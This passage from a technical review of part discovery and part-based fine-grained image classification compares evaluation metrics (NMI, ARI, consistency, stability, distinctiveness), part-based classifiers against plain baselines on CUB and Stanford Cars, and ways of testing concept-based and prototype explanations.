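| Masked restoration | None | ViT-B/14, frozen | 5.14 | 79.00 | 66.56 |
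| Part-DINO | Foreground masks from SAM 3 | ViT-B/14, frozen | 4.35 (nearest keypoint) | 65.45 | 46.00 |

Masked restoration has the highest NMI and ARI, although it uses neither class labels nor masks for the bird images. So class labels are not necessary to find parts that match the annotation. The backbone in masked restoration is completely frozen. When PDiscoFormer's backbone is also completely frozen, its NMI falls to 69.54 and the gap between the two methods widens.

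Much of the progress in the table comes from the backbone. PDiscoNet's NMI rises from 56.87 to 68.63 when a transformer replaces its original backbone and nothing else changes. PDiscoFormer, which also uses different losses, scores less than 5 points higher than that. The transformer therefore accounts for about 70% of the difference between the original PDiscoNet and PDiscoFormer. Masked restoration also depends on its backbone. On PartImageNet with 50 parts, its NMI was more than 14 points lower when Xia and colleagues used the original DINO instead of DINOv2. Comparing a new method on DINOv2 with an old one on a ResNet is therefore a poor way to judge the methods themselves.

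Masks cause a similar problem. Clustered DINO features have an NMI of 50.57 on birds in the older comparisons and 56.92 in the rerun for Part-DINO, which added SAM 3 masks. But the rerun also switched from the original DINO to DINOv2, so the masks' share of the gain is unknown. The same applies to the gains with fewer parts.

The published figures also contain small mistakes. Later papers give PDiscoNet's keypoint error as 7.64 instead of 7.67, and the ARI of region grouping as 21.01 instead of 21.10. One row of the CelebA comparison for Part-DINO is more confusing. It supposedly shows DINO clustering rerun with SAM 3 masks, but for four and eight parts it repeats the figures that van der Klis and colleagues published in 2023, before SAM 3 existed. The row is probably mislabelled, at least in part.

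Most papers report a single run, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports three training runs from different random starts. On birds, its six coarse parts had an average NMI of 59.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1, and an ARI of 33.0 with a standard deviation of 3.4. Its 16 finer parts varied less, with standard deviations of 0.9 for NMI and 1.9 for ARI. Other methods may be more or less stable, but a lead of one or two points from single runs is weak evidence that one method is better. Part-DINO reports no error bars because its authors expected identical results each time, yet a rerun in its appendix gave an NMI of 64.98 instead of 65.45.

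A method's settings can affect its score far more than the random start does. Part-DINO's NMI on the bird test images ranges from 42.57 to 65.45 depending on how finely it divides the image into regions. Choosing such a setting by its score against the keypoints relies on part annotations, even if the method itself does not use them.

Finally, keypoints don't measure a part's extent. Van der Klis and colleagues observed in their visualizations that clustered DINO features followed object edges better than PDiscoNet did, but the bird scores don't measure this. Even on PartImageNet, which has human-drawn part outlines, they reduced each outline to its centroid before computing NMI and ARI. Measuring extent requires comparing whole masks, for example by their intersection over union.

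### Consistency, stability and distinctiveness

NMI and ARI suit methods that assign every position on the object to a part. PARTICUL's detectors and the prototypes of classifiers such as ProtoPNet instead mark one small area each and leave most of the object unlabelled. Following the peak of each map makes more sense for them.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced two scores of this kind. (This is not the Huang of region grouping.) They enlarge the map of a prototype to the size of the image, draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the peak and note which annotated keypoints lie inside. In ProtoPNet each prototype belongs to one class, so they repeat this for all test images of that class. Let $a_{j,i}$ be the share of these images in which keypoint $i$ lies in the box of prototype $j$.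 With $M$ prototypes, the consistency score is

$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[\max_i a_{j,i} \ge 0.8\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. CUB-200-2011 has about 29 test images per species, so the box of a consistent prototype has to contain the same keypoint in about 24 of them.

Only 15.1% to 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent on this test, depending on which of five convolutional backbones it used. In another comparison, one cuckoo prototype matched the wing in some images and the belly or feet in others. Papers on such models had usually shown a few convincing examples, and Huang and colleagues conclude that hand-picked examples are not reliable evidence.

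The score has two weaknesses. First, the share $a_{j,i}$ includes images in which the part is hidden. If the legs are hidden in more than a fifth of the photographs of a species, as they may be for swimming birds, even a perfect leg detector counts as inconsistent. Dividing by the number of images in which the part is visible would fix this. Second, the box has a fixed size, so it covers most of the body of a bird only 100 pixels long, and a detector that marks different parts of that bird in different images can still count as consistent. Scaling the box with the object is safer. For detectors that all classes share, the average should be taken over the whole test set, since a detector could consistently mark the head in some species and the tail in others.

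The stability score is the share of images in which exactly the same keypoints lie in the box before and after adding random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the main experiments. ProtoPNet scored between 53.8 and 60.4. Even a tiny movement of the peak counts as a failure if it moves one keypoint into or out of the box, while a detector that always points at the centre of the picture gets a perfect score. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts both scores to FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds with precise part annotations. These annotations remove the uncertainty about where a part is, but success on artificial birds may not carry over to photographs.

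Distinctiveness, from *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), tests whether the prototypes of a class mark different places. It uses the same kind of box and averages the intersection over union of all pairs of boxes in an image, with a lower average giving a higher score. It detects overlap that PARTICUL's own measure misses. Two detectors on neighbouring grid positions, 16 pixels apart, have separate part maps, but their 72-pixel boxes overlap by 64%. However, distinctiveness does not measure what the boxes contain, so detectors scattered at random over leaves and sky would score well.

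Tomczyk and colleagues computed all three scores on birds for several transformer-based models, including their own, IsoPartFormer, which encodes each discovered part separately.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 2.5 | 54.6 | 64.5 |
| ProtoViT | 30.0 | 71.5 | 89.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 49.2 | 70.9 | 94.8 |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 63.0 | 79.3 | 93.1 |
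| IsoPartFormer | 67.8 | 93.4 | 92.7 |

ProtoViT's prototypes are nearly as distinct as IsoPartFormer's parts but less than half as consistent, so distinctiveness is useful only alongside a measure of what the parts show. PDiscoFormer is less consistent than IsoPartFormer but has a higher NMI with 16 parts (73.4 compared with 68.6). These two scores can disagree because consistency depends only on the area around a part's peak, while NMI depends on which part covers each keypoint. A large part covering the breast, belly and wing lowers NMI by merging three keypoints, but its peak may always be on the breast. The number of parts also differs, since IsoPartFormer classifies with six coarse parts, which have an NMI of only 56.8.

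Classification accuracy can't replace these measures when choosing settings within a model. Huang and colleagues found that more consistent prototype models were generally more accurate, but that correlation was between very different models. When Tomczyk and colleagues increased the number of coarse parts from three to eight, NMI rose from 44.7 to 68.9 while accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.4%.

### Checks that need no annotations

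Most new image collections have no annotated parts, so the simplest check is to mark the detector's peak on random images and count how often it falls on the part. The person counting should write down what is under the peak before hearing the detector's proposed name, because someone expecting a leg can easily mistake a blurry patch near the feet for one. Fifty images per detector give a usable estimate. If the peak is on the head in 45 of them, the true rate is probably between 79% and 96%. Ten images are too few, since a detector that is right only 75% of the time gets all ten right in about 6% of cases. The images with the strongest responses can help in choosing a name, but they should not be included in the count.

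As with clustering and factorisation, it is useful to repeat the training from another random start and measure how well the two runs agree. For methods that divide the whole object, one can compute ARI between the runs, treating one run's labels as the annotation. For separate detectors, one can count the images in which the peaks of matching detectors are within one grid position. If the backbone is frozen, it is the same in both runs, so agreement may only reflect a shared bias, such as a tendency to respond at the corner of the picture.

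Image transformations expose that kind of bias. If the photograph moves 32 pixels to the right, the peak should move two positions to the right on a grid with 16 pixels between positions. Cutting both versions from a larger photograph avoids blank borders, which the detector could respond to. Mirroring, small rotations and changes of scale also work if one reverses the transformation before comparing the peaks, as PDiscoNet's equivariance loss does with whole maps. Mild noise is another useful test, but one still has to compare the peak positions. Van der Klis and colleagues showed that PDiscoNet's accuracy falls more slowly under noise than that of region grouping, but accuracy does not measure whether the part maps stayed in place.

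PDiscoNet, SCOPS and several other methods train on shifted and rotated images, so they should pass tests with those transformations almost by design. Tests with mirroring or a change of lighting may be more informative. A detector that always marks the brightest spot would follow every shift and rotation perfectly, even if that spot were on the beak of one bird and the wing of the next. Only a comparison between different objects can rule out this kind of inconsistency.

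If the parts matter enough, it is worth annotating a small sample. Marking five points in each of 100 images takes at most 500 clicks and is enough for a rough consistency score. The same points also provide a baseline score for a trivial detector that always marks the centre of the object, and a discovered part should clearly beat that score.

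## Telling similar classes apart from their parts

Nearly every bird has a head, a belly and two wings, so finding a head does little to narrow down the species. Two sparrow species differ in how the head looks. Pardyl and colleagues measured how much this matters with DisParQ, which gives each part pattern it finds an attribute describing how that part differs from the typical case. Without the attributes, a linear classifier's accuracy fell by 12.2 percentage points.

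Researchers give a classifier information about a part's appearance by cropping the photograph around the part, weighting the feature map with the part map, or comparing image regions with learned prototypes.

### Cropping the photograph around each part

Simon and Rodner crop two squares around each of the ten channel peaks that their constellation model selects. For a photograph of width $W$ and height $H$, the squares have sides of $\sqrt{WH/5}$ and $\sqrt{WH/16}$, or 194 and 108 pixels for a 500 by 375 photograph. VGG19 processes each crop as a separate image, and the method keeps the 4,096 values from a late layer. If a channel did not fire, the method uses the values for an average image in place of the missing crop's.

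For birds, the method also estimates a box around the whole animal. It generates many candidate boxes and keeps the one that the network classifies most confidently. The twenty crops, the box and the whole photograph together give 90,112 values, from which a linear support vector machine predicts the species.

Simon and Rodner repeated the experiment with random channels to find out how much the choice of channels matters. The table shows the accuracy with VGG19.

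| Dataset | Whole image only | With random channels | With constellation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011, birds | 71.94% | 79.44% | 81.01% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 88.76% | 90.42% | 91.60% |
| Oxford Flowers | 93.07% | 94.20% | 95.34% |

On birds, random channels account for 7.5 of the 9.1 points gained. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding several local patches, and choosing channels that behave like parts added only 1.6 points. Some of the 7.5 points may come from the estimated box, which the classifier for birds also received. The channels of a trained network also tend to respond to distinctive details, even when the channels are chosen at random, so cropping at random positions would have been a stricter control.

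Choosing the right channels accounted for about half of the gain on flowers and slightly less on pets. It also accounted for half of the gain on birds with the weaker AlexNet, so a better backbone may reduce the benefit of selection.

Parts can also help when they are used only during training. Simon and Rodner generated candidate boxes for each training photograph and kept those containing at least three of the photograph's five best-fitting parts, which left about 48 boxes per bird photograph. Training AlexNet further on these crops gave 67.97% accuracy, compared with 66.10% for whole photographs and 67.24% for hand-drawn bounding boxes.

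Later networks trained the part detectors together with the classifier. In a comparison by Xu-Darme and colleagues, MA-CNN, which also crops patches, reached 86.5% on birds and 92.8% on Stanford Cars, compared with 83.3% and 89.3% for an ordinary VGG-19. MA-CNN combines the parts with features of the whole image, which usually improves accuracy a great deal. For example, the earlier method OPAM scored 80.7% on birds with parts alone and 85.8% with the whole image added. However, nobody can then trace the decision to the parts alone.

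### A separate classifier for each part

Cropping requires a pass through the network for every patch. PARTICUL's classifier needs only one pass, because it takes the part's appearance from the feature map. It multiplies the feature vectors by the part map and pools the result into one vector per part. If the pooling is a sum, the computation is

$$v_i = \sum_{h,w} P^{(i)}_{h,w}\,F_{h,w}, \qquad \text{class scores} = \sum_{i=1}^{p} g_i(v_i)$$

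Here $P^{(i)}$ is the map of part $i$, and $g_i$ is a shallow network that turns the part's vector into a score for every class. Each $g_i$ has two intermediate layers of 4,096 neurons and about 20 million weights, roughly as many as all the convolutional layers of VGG19 combined. The model uses no whole-image features, so a person can read off how much each part contributed to each species' score.

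| Number of parts | CUB-200-2011 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| 4 | 79.2% | 84.2% |
| 6 | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 82.3% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary VGG-19, whole image | 83.3% | 89.3% |

Accuracy on birds rises by about nine points when the number of parts increases from two to four, but doesn't improve between eight and ten. With ten parts, the classifier comes within a point of the ordinary network on both datasets. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that the detectors pick out the most relevant of the 196 feature vectors. That is plausible, although each vector can also contain information from other parts of the photograph. They don't compare the result with ten vectors from randomly chosen channels, although random channels did surprisingly well in Simon and Rodner's experiment.

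Xu-Darme and colleagues also examined the test images that only the ordinary network classified correctly. In 80% of these cases on birds and 77% on cars, at least one of the part classifiers had the right answer. They suggest that weighting the parts better could therefore improve the model. But with several classifiers, one will sometimes be right by chance, and the paper gives no control for this. If each of $p$ classifiers is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is

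$$1-(1-q)^p$$

If ten classifiers guessed among all 200 species, at least one would be right only 5% of the time. Part classifiers do better because even a poor one can usually tell a sparrow from a gull. If each narrowed the choice to seven similar species and then guessed, the formula with $q = 1/7$ would give 79%, almost the reported 80%, even though none of them could tell the similar species apart. Real part classifiers probably make many of the same mistakes, which lowers the figure expected by chance, so the 80% may still reflect some ability to tell similar species apart.

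A simple control is to take the ordinary network's second choice for each of these images, a wrong but usually similar class, and count how often at least one part classifier picks it. If this happens nearly as often, the 80% means little. Either way, the figure is an upper limit on the images that new weights could recover. The weights would have to favour the right classifier without using the correct answer, and they could cause errors on images that the model now gets right.

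PDiscoNet also combines scores from separate parts, but it trains the backbone at the same time. Van der Klis and colleagues report 87.49% accuracy on birds with 16 parts, compared with 85.35% for a plain ResNet-101 that they trained in the same setting. It is unclear how much of this gain depends on good parts. Removing the orthogonality loss made the parts much worse, but accuracy was still 0.8 points above the plain network's.

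On the mixed images of PartImageNet, PDiscoNet reached at most 89.00% accuracy, compared with 90.81% for the plain network. With 8 parts, removing the concentration loss raised accuracy from 88.58% to 90.32% but lowered NMI from 27 to 20. The constraints that produce recognisable parts can therefore reduce accuracy.

### Comparing regions with prototypes

ProtoPNet, published in 2019, classifies a photograph by comparing it with stored examples. Each class has several prototypes, which are vectors of the same kind as the feature vectors. For each prototype $p_j$, the network computes the similarity to the feature vector at every grid position and keeps the highest value. The score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of these values:

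$$s_j = \max_{h,w}\,\mathrm{sim}(f_{h,w},\,p_j), \qquad \text{score}_c = \sum_j w_{c,j}\,s_j$$

During training, the method repeatedly replaces each prototype with a feature vector from a real training image, so a person can look at the matching patch. The explanation then takes the form "this wing looks like that wing".

Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, attribute the difficulty of training such models to the fact that the features and the prototypes change at the same time. ProtoPNet needs several training stages, as well as extra losses to stop its prototypes from becoming alike. OPAL avoids this by fixing the prototypes in advance and training only the network:

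1. A 1 × 1 convolution turns the backbone's feature map into five channels per class, or 1,000 channels for 200 bird species.
2. At each grid position, a softmax across all channels makes the values add up to 1, so the channels compete for the position.
3. The method keeps the highest value of each channel and scales the resulting list to length 1. Call this list $z$.
4. Each class has a fixed anchor $a_c$, which is $1/\sqrt{5}$ for the class's own five channels and 0 for the rest. The score of the class is $-\lVert z-a_c\rVert$.

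Since $z$ and $a_c$ both have length 1,

$$\lVert z-a_c\rVert^2 = 2-\frac{2}{\sqrt5}\sum_{k\in c} z_k$$

The predicted class is the one whose five channel peaks have the largest sum, which favours classes that match in several places. For example, a species with peaks of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 totals 2.3 before scaling, and beats one with peaks of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which totals 2.1. The positions of the predicted class's five peaks serve as the explanation.

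For birds, the softmax across channels spread the five peaks from fewer than two different grid positions to nearly five, on average, although neighbouring positions may still show the same part.

OPAL's output needs to be rescaled before it is used as a probability. The distance between $z$ and an anchor is never more than $\sqrt2$, so with 200 classes the softmax in the training loss gives even a perfect match a probability of only about 2%. The ranking of the classes is unaffected.

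With the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL reached 85.6% accuracy on birds and 90.3% on cars, compared with 84.2% and 87.8% for the plain network. Carretero and colleagues' ablation suggests that little of this gain comes from finding parts. Accuracy was 85.0% on birds and 90.6% on cars when they kept the fixed anchors but removed the competition between channels and replaced the peaks with averages over the whole grid.

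The plain networks in the comparison also seem weak. On birds, the larger ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Base scored 81.7% and 82.1%, below the Tiny version, which suggests that the training settings did not suit them. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.4% on birds and 92.4% on cars for a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny. OPAL scores lower on both, even though Carretero and colleagues cropped the bird photographs to the annotated bounding boxes.

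ProtoQuant takes the opposite approach and freezes the backbone while it learns the prototypes. It first learns a codebook, a list of prototypes that all classes share, in much the same way as k-means but with cosine similarity. Janusz and colleagues suggest ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for CUB. To classify a photograph, ProtoQuant computes

$$p_{h,w}(m) = \frac{e^{\alpha\cos(f_{h,w},\,c_m)}}{\sum_{m'} e^{\alpha\cos(f_{h,w},\,c_{m'})}}, \qquad s_m = \max_{h,w}\, p_{h,w}(m), \qquad \text{scores} = Ws$$

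where $c_m$ is prototype $m$ and a large $\alpha$ gives nearly the whole share of a position to one prototype. The second training stage uses the class labels to learn the matrix $W$. Its entries cannot be negative, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class. The backbone is frozen only during these two stages. It comes from a classifier that someone has already trained on the species or car models.

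With ConvNeXt-Tiny, ProtoQuant scored 87.6% on birds, 0.8 points below the plain network, and 92.6% on cars, 0.2 points above it. However, a class score can draw on thousands of prototypes, too many for a person to check. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most heavily weighted prototypes per class, accuracy on birds dropped to 67.2%. Further training raised it to 86.1%, a little over two points below the plain network.

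Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the prototypes are parts. It was 87.7% with 4,000 prototypes and 87.4% with 128,000. On a 7 by 7 grid, the CUB training photographs yield about 294,000 feature vectors, so the larger set has one prototype for every two or three vectors, and many of its prototypes can represent only a few individual patches.

### Accuracy in 2026

The VGG19 results are now mainly of historical interest, because ordinary classifiers have improved so much. In *DINOv3* (2025), a linear classifier on frozen whole-image features from a 7-billion-parameter transformer reached 92.4% on CUB and 95.0% on Stanford Cars. Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler (2026), in *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation*, reached 92.8% on birds with a much smaller transformer, ViT-B/16. They used written descriptions of the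 birds during training, but the trained classifier needs only the photograph. The plain ViT-B/16 in their comparison, trained without the descriptions, reached 90.3%.

Their figures for cars are harder to interpret because they list 83.6% for the plain transformer, well below the 89.3% that Xu-Darme and colleagues obtained with the much older VGG-19.

General models that answer questions about images do not get the best results on these datasets. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), the better of two versions of LLaVA reached 86.3% on birds and 91.7% on cars after fine-tuning.

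The best part-based classifiers come close to the leading figure on birds. IsoPartFormer, the transformer model of Tomczyk and colleagues, reached 92.5% with three coarse parts. The best models of each kind also differ in backbone, image size and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of parts. The next table pairs each part-based classifier with a plain classifier on the same backbone, with both figures taken from the same paper. For DINOv2, the plain classifier is a linear classifier on the whole-image vector.

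| Backbone | Part-based classifier | Birds, plain | Birds, parts | Cars, plain | Cars, parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | PARTICUL, 10 parts | 83.3% | 82.3% | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-101 | PDiscoNet, 16 parts | 85.4% | 87.5% | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | ProtoQuant | 84.5% | 82.5% | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | OPAL | 84.2% | 85.6% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | ProtoQuant | 88.4% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
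| DeiT-Small, a transformer | ProtoQuant | 86.9% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| DINOv2, frozen | ProtoQuant | 90.4% | 84.9% | 93.2% | 91.3% |
| DINOv2, frozen | DisParQ | 90.4% | 89.4% | 93.2% | 91.0% |

On birds, the part-based classifier was more accurate in only two of the eight comparisons, and one of those was OPAL, which was compared with a weak baseline. On cars, it was more accurate in three comparisons and less accurate in four. With DINOv2, the strongest backbone in the table, using parts lowered accuracy on both datasets. ProtoQuant lost 5.5 points on birds with DINOv2, perhaps because Pardyl and colleagues did not first train the backbone on the bird species.

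One likely reason for the losses with DINOv2 is that its whole-image vector contains much of the information about the species. In *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026), a classifier using this vector scored 89.5% on birds, while one using the average of the patch vectors scored 68.6%. A method that averages patches into part vectors therefore starts at a disadvantage. DisParQ partly avoids this by training a decoder to predict the whole-image vector from the parts. The effect depends on how the backbone was pre-trained, since the two kinds of vector gave similar results for a transformer trained with class labels.

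Choosing local evidence may still help a strong network in other ways. In a comparison by Venkataramanan and colleagues, TransFG, a transformer that uses its attention values to select informative patches, scores 91.7% on birds, 1.4 points more than the plain ViT-B/16. They took these figures from separate publications, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. TransFG also doesn't require a patch to show the same part in every image, so its result is better evidence for using local detail than for using consistent parts.

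In 2026, the better reason to choose a part-based classifier is that its decisions are easier to inspect, and some designs make this easier than others. PARTICUL and PDiscoNet add up the part scores to get the final score, so anyone can look up how much a part such as the wing contributed. DisParQ's decoder mixes the parts before classification, so measuring the wing's contribution requires removing the wing and running the decoder again. In either case, showing that the evidence actually comes from the wing takes a separate test.

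A claim that parts improve accuracy should be checked first against a well-trained plain classifier with the same backbone, image size and cropping, and then against a control that uses local patches chosen without regard to parts. The size of the test set also matters. CUB has 5,794 test images, so at around 85% accuracy the standard error is about half a percentage point, and a one-point gain in a single run is weak evidence.

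## Explaining a decision by its parts and testing the explanation

A part-based explanation gives the contribution of each part of an object to a classifier's decision. Some classifiers produce one automatically, because they compute the class score by adding up part scores. Others need a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method searches the trained network for recurring patterns and estimates their influence. Either kind can mislead even when the contributions add up exactly to the class score, because a score credited to the wing may depend on pixels outside it.

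### Adding up part scores

PARTICUL's classifier adds up the scores of its parts, and PDiscoNet averages them. Suppose a model of this kind scores the head, breast and tail of a bird for two species:

| Part | Song sparrow | Lincoln's sparrow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2.0 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Breast | 3.1 | 1.5 | +1.6 |
| Tail | 1.4 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| Class score | 6.5 | 5.3 | +1.2 |

The song sparrow scores 1.2 higher than Lincoln's sparrow, which a softmax over the two classes turns into a probability of 77%. Without the breast's contribution, Lincoln's sparrow would score 0.4 higher instead.

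The differences between the classes' scores are more informative than the scores themselves. The head counts against the decision, although the song sparrow's scores alone make it look like the second most important reason for it. If the head's classifier added 5 to both species' scores, the decision would stay the same, but the head would seem to dominate it.

With 200 species, someone has to choose which classes to compare. Tomczyk and colleagues compare the predicted class with the average of the next three, so the parts' contributions add up to its lead over that average. In one of their examples, IsoPartFormer mistook a Boeing 747-300 for a 747-200, which differs mainly in the length of the upper deck. The explanation traces the mistake to the front of the fuselage, which includes the upper deck and supplied most of the evidence. Only 7% came from the tail, which looks the same on both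 aircraft.

An exact sum is only limited evidence for an explanation by parts. Many ordinary networks average their last feature map and apply a linear layer, so their class scores also split exactly over any division of the grid, even one into arbitrary squares. The sum shows how the network combined its feature vectors, but not which pixels influenced those vectors.

### Finding concepts in a trained classifier

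Researchers usually call the patterns in post-hoc explanations "concepts", because the patterns include textures and backgrounds as well as parts. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) builds on three earlier methods. ACE cuts images into small segments and clusters the segments' activations. ICE replaces the clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation, which Collins and colleagues also used. CRAFT factorises the activations of image crops and can split a concept into smaller ones. It ranks concepts by their Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the classifier's output comes from varying each concept.

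Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, work through how ICE arrives at its contributions. The classifier averages the last feature map over all positions, multiplies the result by the class weights $w$ and adds a constant $\beta$. If $c_k$ is the $k$-th pattern and $\bar s_k$ is the average of its map, then

$$\text{class score} \approx \beta + \sum_k \bar s_k\,(w\cdot c_k)$$

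and each term of the sum is the contribution of one concept.

Suppose an image has two grid positions, with feature vectors (2, 2, 3) and (4, 2, 0). The pattern (2, 1, 0) stands for a head and (0, 1, 3) for a leg. The head map is (1, 2), with an average of 1.5, and the leg map is (1, 0), with an average of 0.5. If the class weights are (1, 0.5, −0.5), the head pattern scores 2.5 and the leg pattern −1. The head contributes 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 and the leg 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, for a total of 3.25. The original classifier applies the weights to the average feature vector, (3, 2, 1.5), and gets the same score apart from the constant.

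The two totals agree because the patterns reproduce the feature vectors exactly. Real factorisations leave an error, so the contributions explain a slightly different classifier that receives the reconstructed activations. Bhusal and colleagues measured the effect on images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly. When they gave the network CRAFT's reconstructed activations, it recognised only 40% of the train images. For English springer spaniels, CRAFT and ICE preserved the correct label but changed the class probabilities considerably.

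### Making the concepts reproduce the prediction

FACE adds this requirement to the factorisation. With $A$ for the activations, $S$ for the maps, $C$ for the patterns and $h$ for the rest of the classifier, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert A-SC\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\Vert\,h(SC)\big) \quad\text{with all entries of } S \text{ and } C \text{ at least } 0$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the class probabilities from the reconstructed activations differ from the original ones, and is zero if they are identical. The usual correction factors for factorisation do not work with this term, so FACE uses gradient descent and sets negative entries to zero after each step.

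Bhusal and colleagues compared the methods with 25 concepts per class. Their deletion test removes the most important concepts from the activations one by one and measures how fast accuracy falls, with a higher score meaning a faster fall. The table shows the results for ten ImageNet classes.

| Network and method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
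| ResNet-34, CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| ResNet-34, FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |
| MobileNetV2, ICE | 0.117 | 0.469 | 0.346 |
| MobileNetV2, CRAFT | 0.191 | 0.400 | 0.646 |
| MobileNetV2, FACE | 0.180 | 0.221 | 0.882 |

ICE reconstructs the activations best on both networks but preserves the predictions worst, so a low reconstruction error does not reliably show that an explanation describes the classifier. FACE's advantage in KL divergence is small on ResNet-34 and large on MobileNetV2. Part of this advantage is expected because FACE minimises the divergence directly. The deletion score is more independent evidence, but it is measured by removing concepts from the activations rather than the photograph, so it does not test whether the evidence came from the highlighted region.

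The methods also identify different parts as important. For rabbits, CRAFT ranks the head first and FACE the fur on the body. For people with grey hair, CRAFT highlights the hair, ICE the forehead and FACE the face. Different sets of patterns can reproduce the same activations, and therefore the same prediction, while assigning importance differently. Preserving the prediction therefore rules out some wrong explanations but can't identify a single right one, so it doesn't establish Bhusal and colleagues' conclusion that FACE reveals what the network really uses. The weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning for each dataset. On ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, a small weight helped and a very large one made the explanations worse, while on CelebA much larger weights still helped.

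### When the contributions are complete

Kůr and colleagues call contributions complete if their sum plus a constant equals the original class score. They show that two separate errors can prevent this. The reconstructed activations may give a different score, and the contributions plus the constant may not add up to that score either.

For a final linear layer, the reconstruction error limits the first of these errors. The class score can change by at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the original and reconstructed feature vectors. The weight vector in the example above has a length of 1.22, so missing the average feature vector by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.12. In tests on a ResNet-50, the actual error was about a quarter of this limit just before the final layer and a tenth of the corresponding limit one step earlier. Measuring the change in the score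 is therefore better than relying on the limit.

The second error disappears if everything after the concepts is linear. Removing a concept from the complete set, adding it to an empty set, and multiplying it by its gradient then all give the same contribution. With nonlinear layers, these rules can give different contributions. Suppose the score is $\max(0, a+b-1)$ and both concepts $a$ and $b$ equal 1, so the score is 1. Removing either concept lowers the score to 0, so each gets a contribution of 1 and the total is 2. Adding either concept to an empty set leaves the score at 0, so each gets 0. Neither total matches the score. Anyone explaining an earlier layer therefore has to state which rule they used. The same problem arises when explaining probabilities instead of class scores, because the softmax is nonlinear.

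Completeness does not depend on whether a person can recognise the concepts. In the ResNet-50 tests, the contributions added up as exactly for PCA as for non-negative factorisation, even though PCA's patterns often blend several parts.

In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) find concepts by factorisation and combine them with a small attention network rather than a sum. On 200 skin photographs, their classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) using only 2 of 10 concepts. They rank the concepts by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's probability and ignore its sign, so the ranking doesn't distinguish concepts that support the diagnosis from those that count against it.

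### Evidence from outside the part

A more serious objection, which applies even to an exact sum, is that information from the background or neighbouring parts can leak into a part's score through the network's large receptive fields. Van der Klis and colleagues concede this for PDiscoNet.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this in classifiers that compare image regions with prototypes:

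1. They find the prototype that responds most strongly to a test photograph.
2. They draw a box around the strongest tenth of its enlarged map. This is the box that the explanation would show to a user.
3. In 40 small steps, they change the pixels outside the box so as to weaken the response as much as possible. The pixels inside stay the same.
4. They measure how much the response falls, how far the box moves, how many prototypes of other classes overtake the original one, and how much accuracy drops.

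If the response depended only on the box, none of these measures would change. In one example, the response fell by 75%. Of the four models tested on CUB-200-2011, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except the movement of the box, and a later model, TesNet, was the least vulnerable. Replacing the ResNet backbone with VGG16 improved the results, probably because VGG16 has a narrower receptive field.

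The changes in this test are adversarial, meaning that an algorithm searches for the most damaging ones. The test therefore shows that pixels outside the box can control the score, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute to it in an ordinary photograph. Sacha and colleagues also cite *This looks like that... does it?* (2021), which found that ProtoPNet's explanations do not withstand JPEG compression, an ordinary change to an image.

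Training can reduce the leakage. Sacha and colleagues pass each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the active region blacked out, and penalise any change in the prototype's map. They also cover random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. This made all four models more robust, but the second pass lengthened training by about 40%.

Another option is to take the features from an earlier layer. On VGG19's 28 by 28 grid, for example, pixels more than about 58 pixels from a feature vector's position cannot affect it. The earlier features are less specialised, so using them may lower accuracy.

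### Pictures that show the wrong place

The image shown with a score can highlight the wrong region even if the score depends only on the right part. When Xu-Darme and colleagues tested ProtoTree, the enlarged map made the model appear to rely on the background, but a more faithful visualisation largely ruled this out.

The problem is probably common, because at least four later prototype models inherited ProtoPNet's code for drawing patches. That code calculates the size of the receptive field but never uses it.

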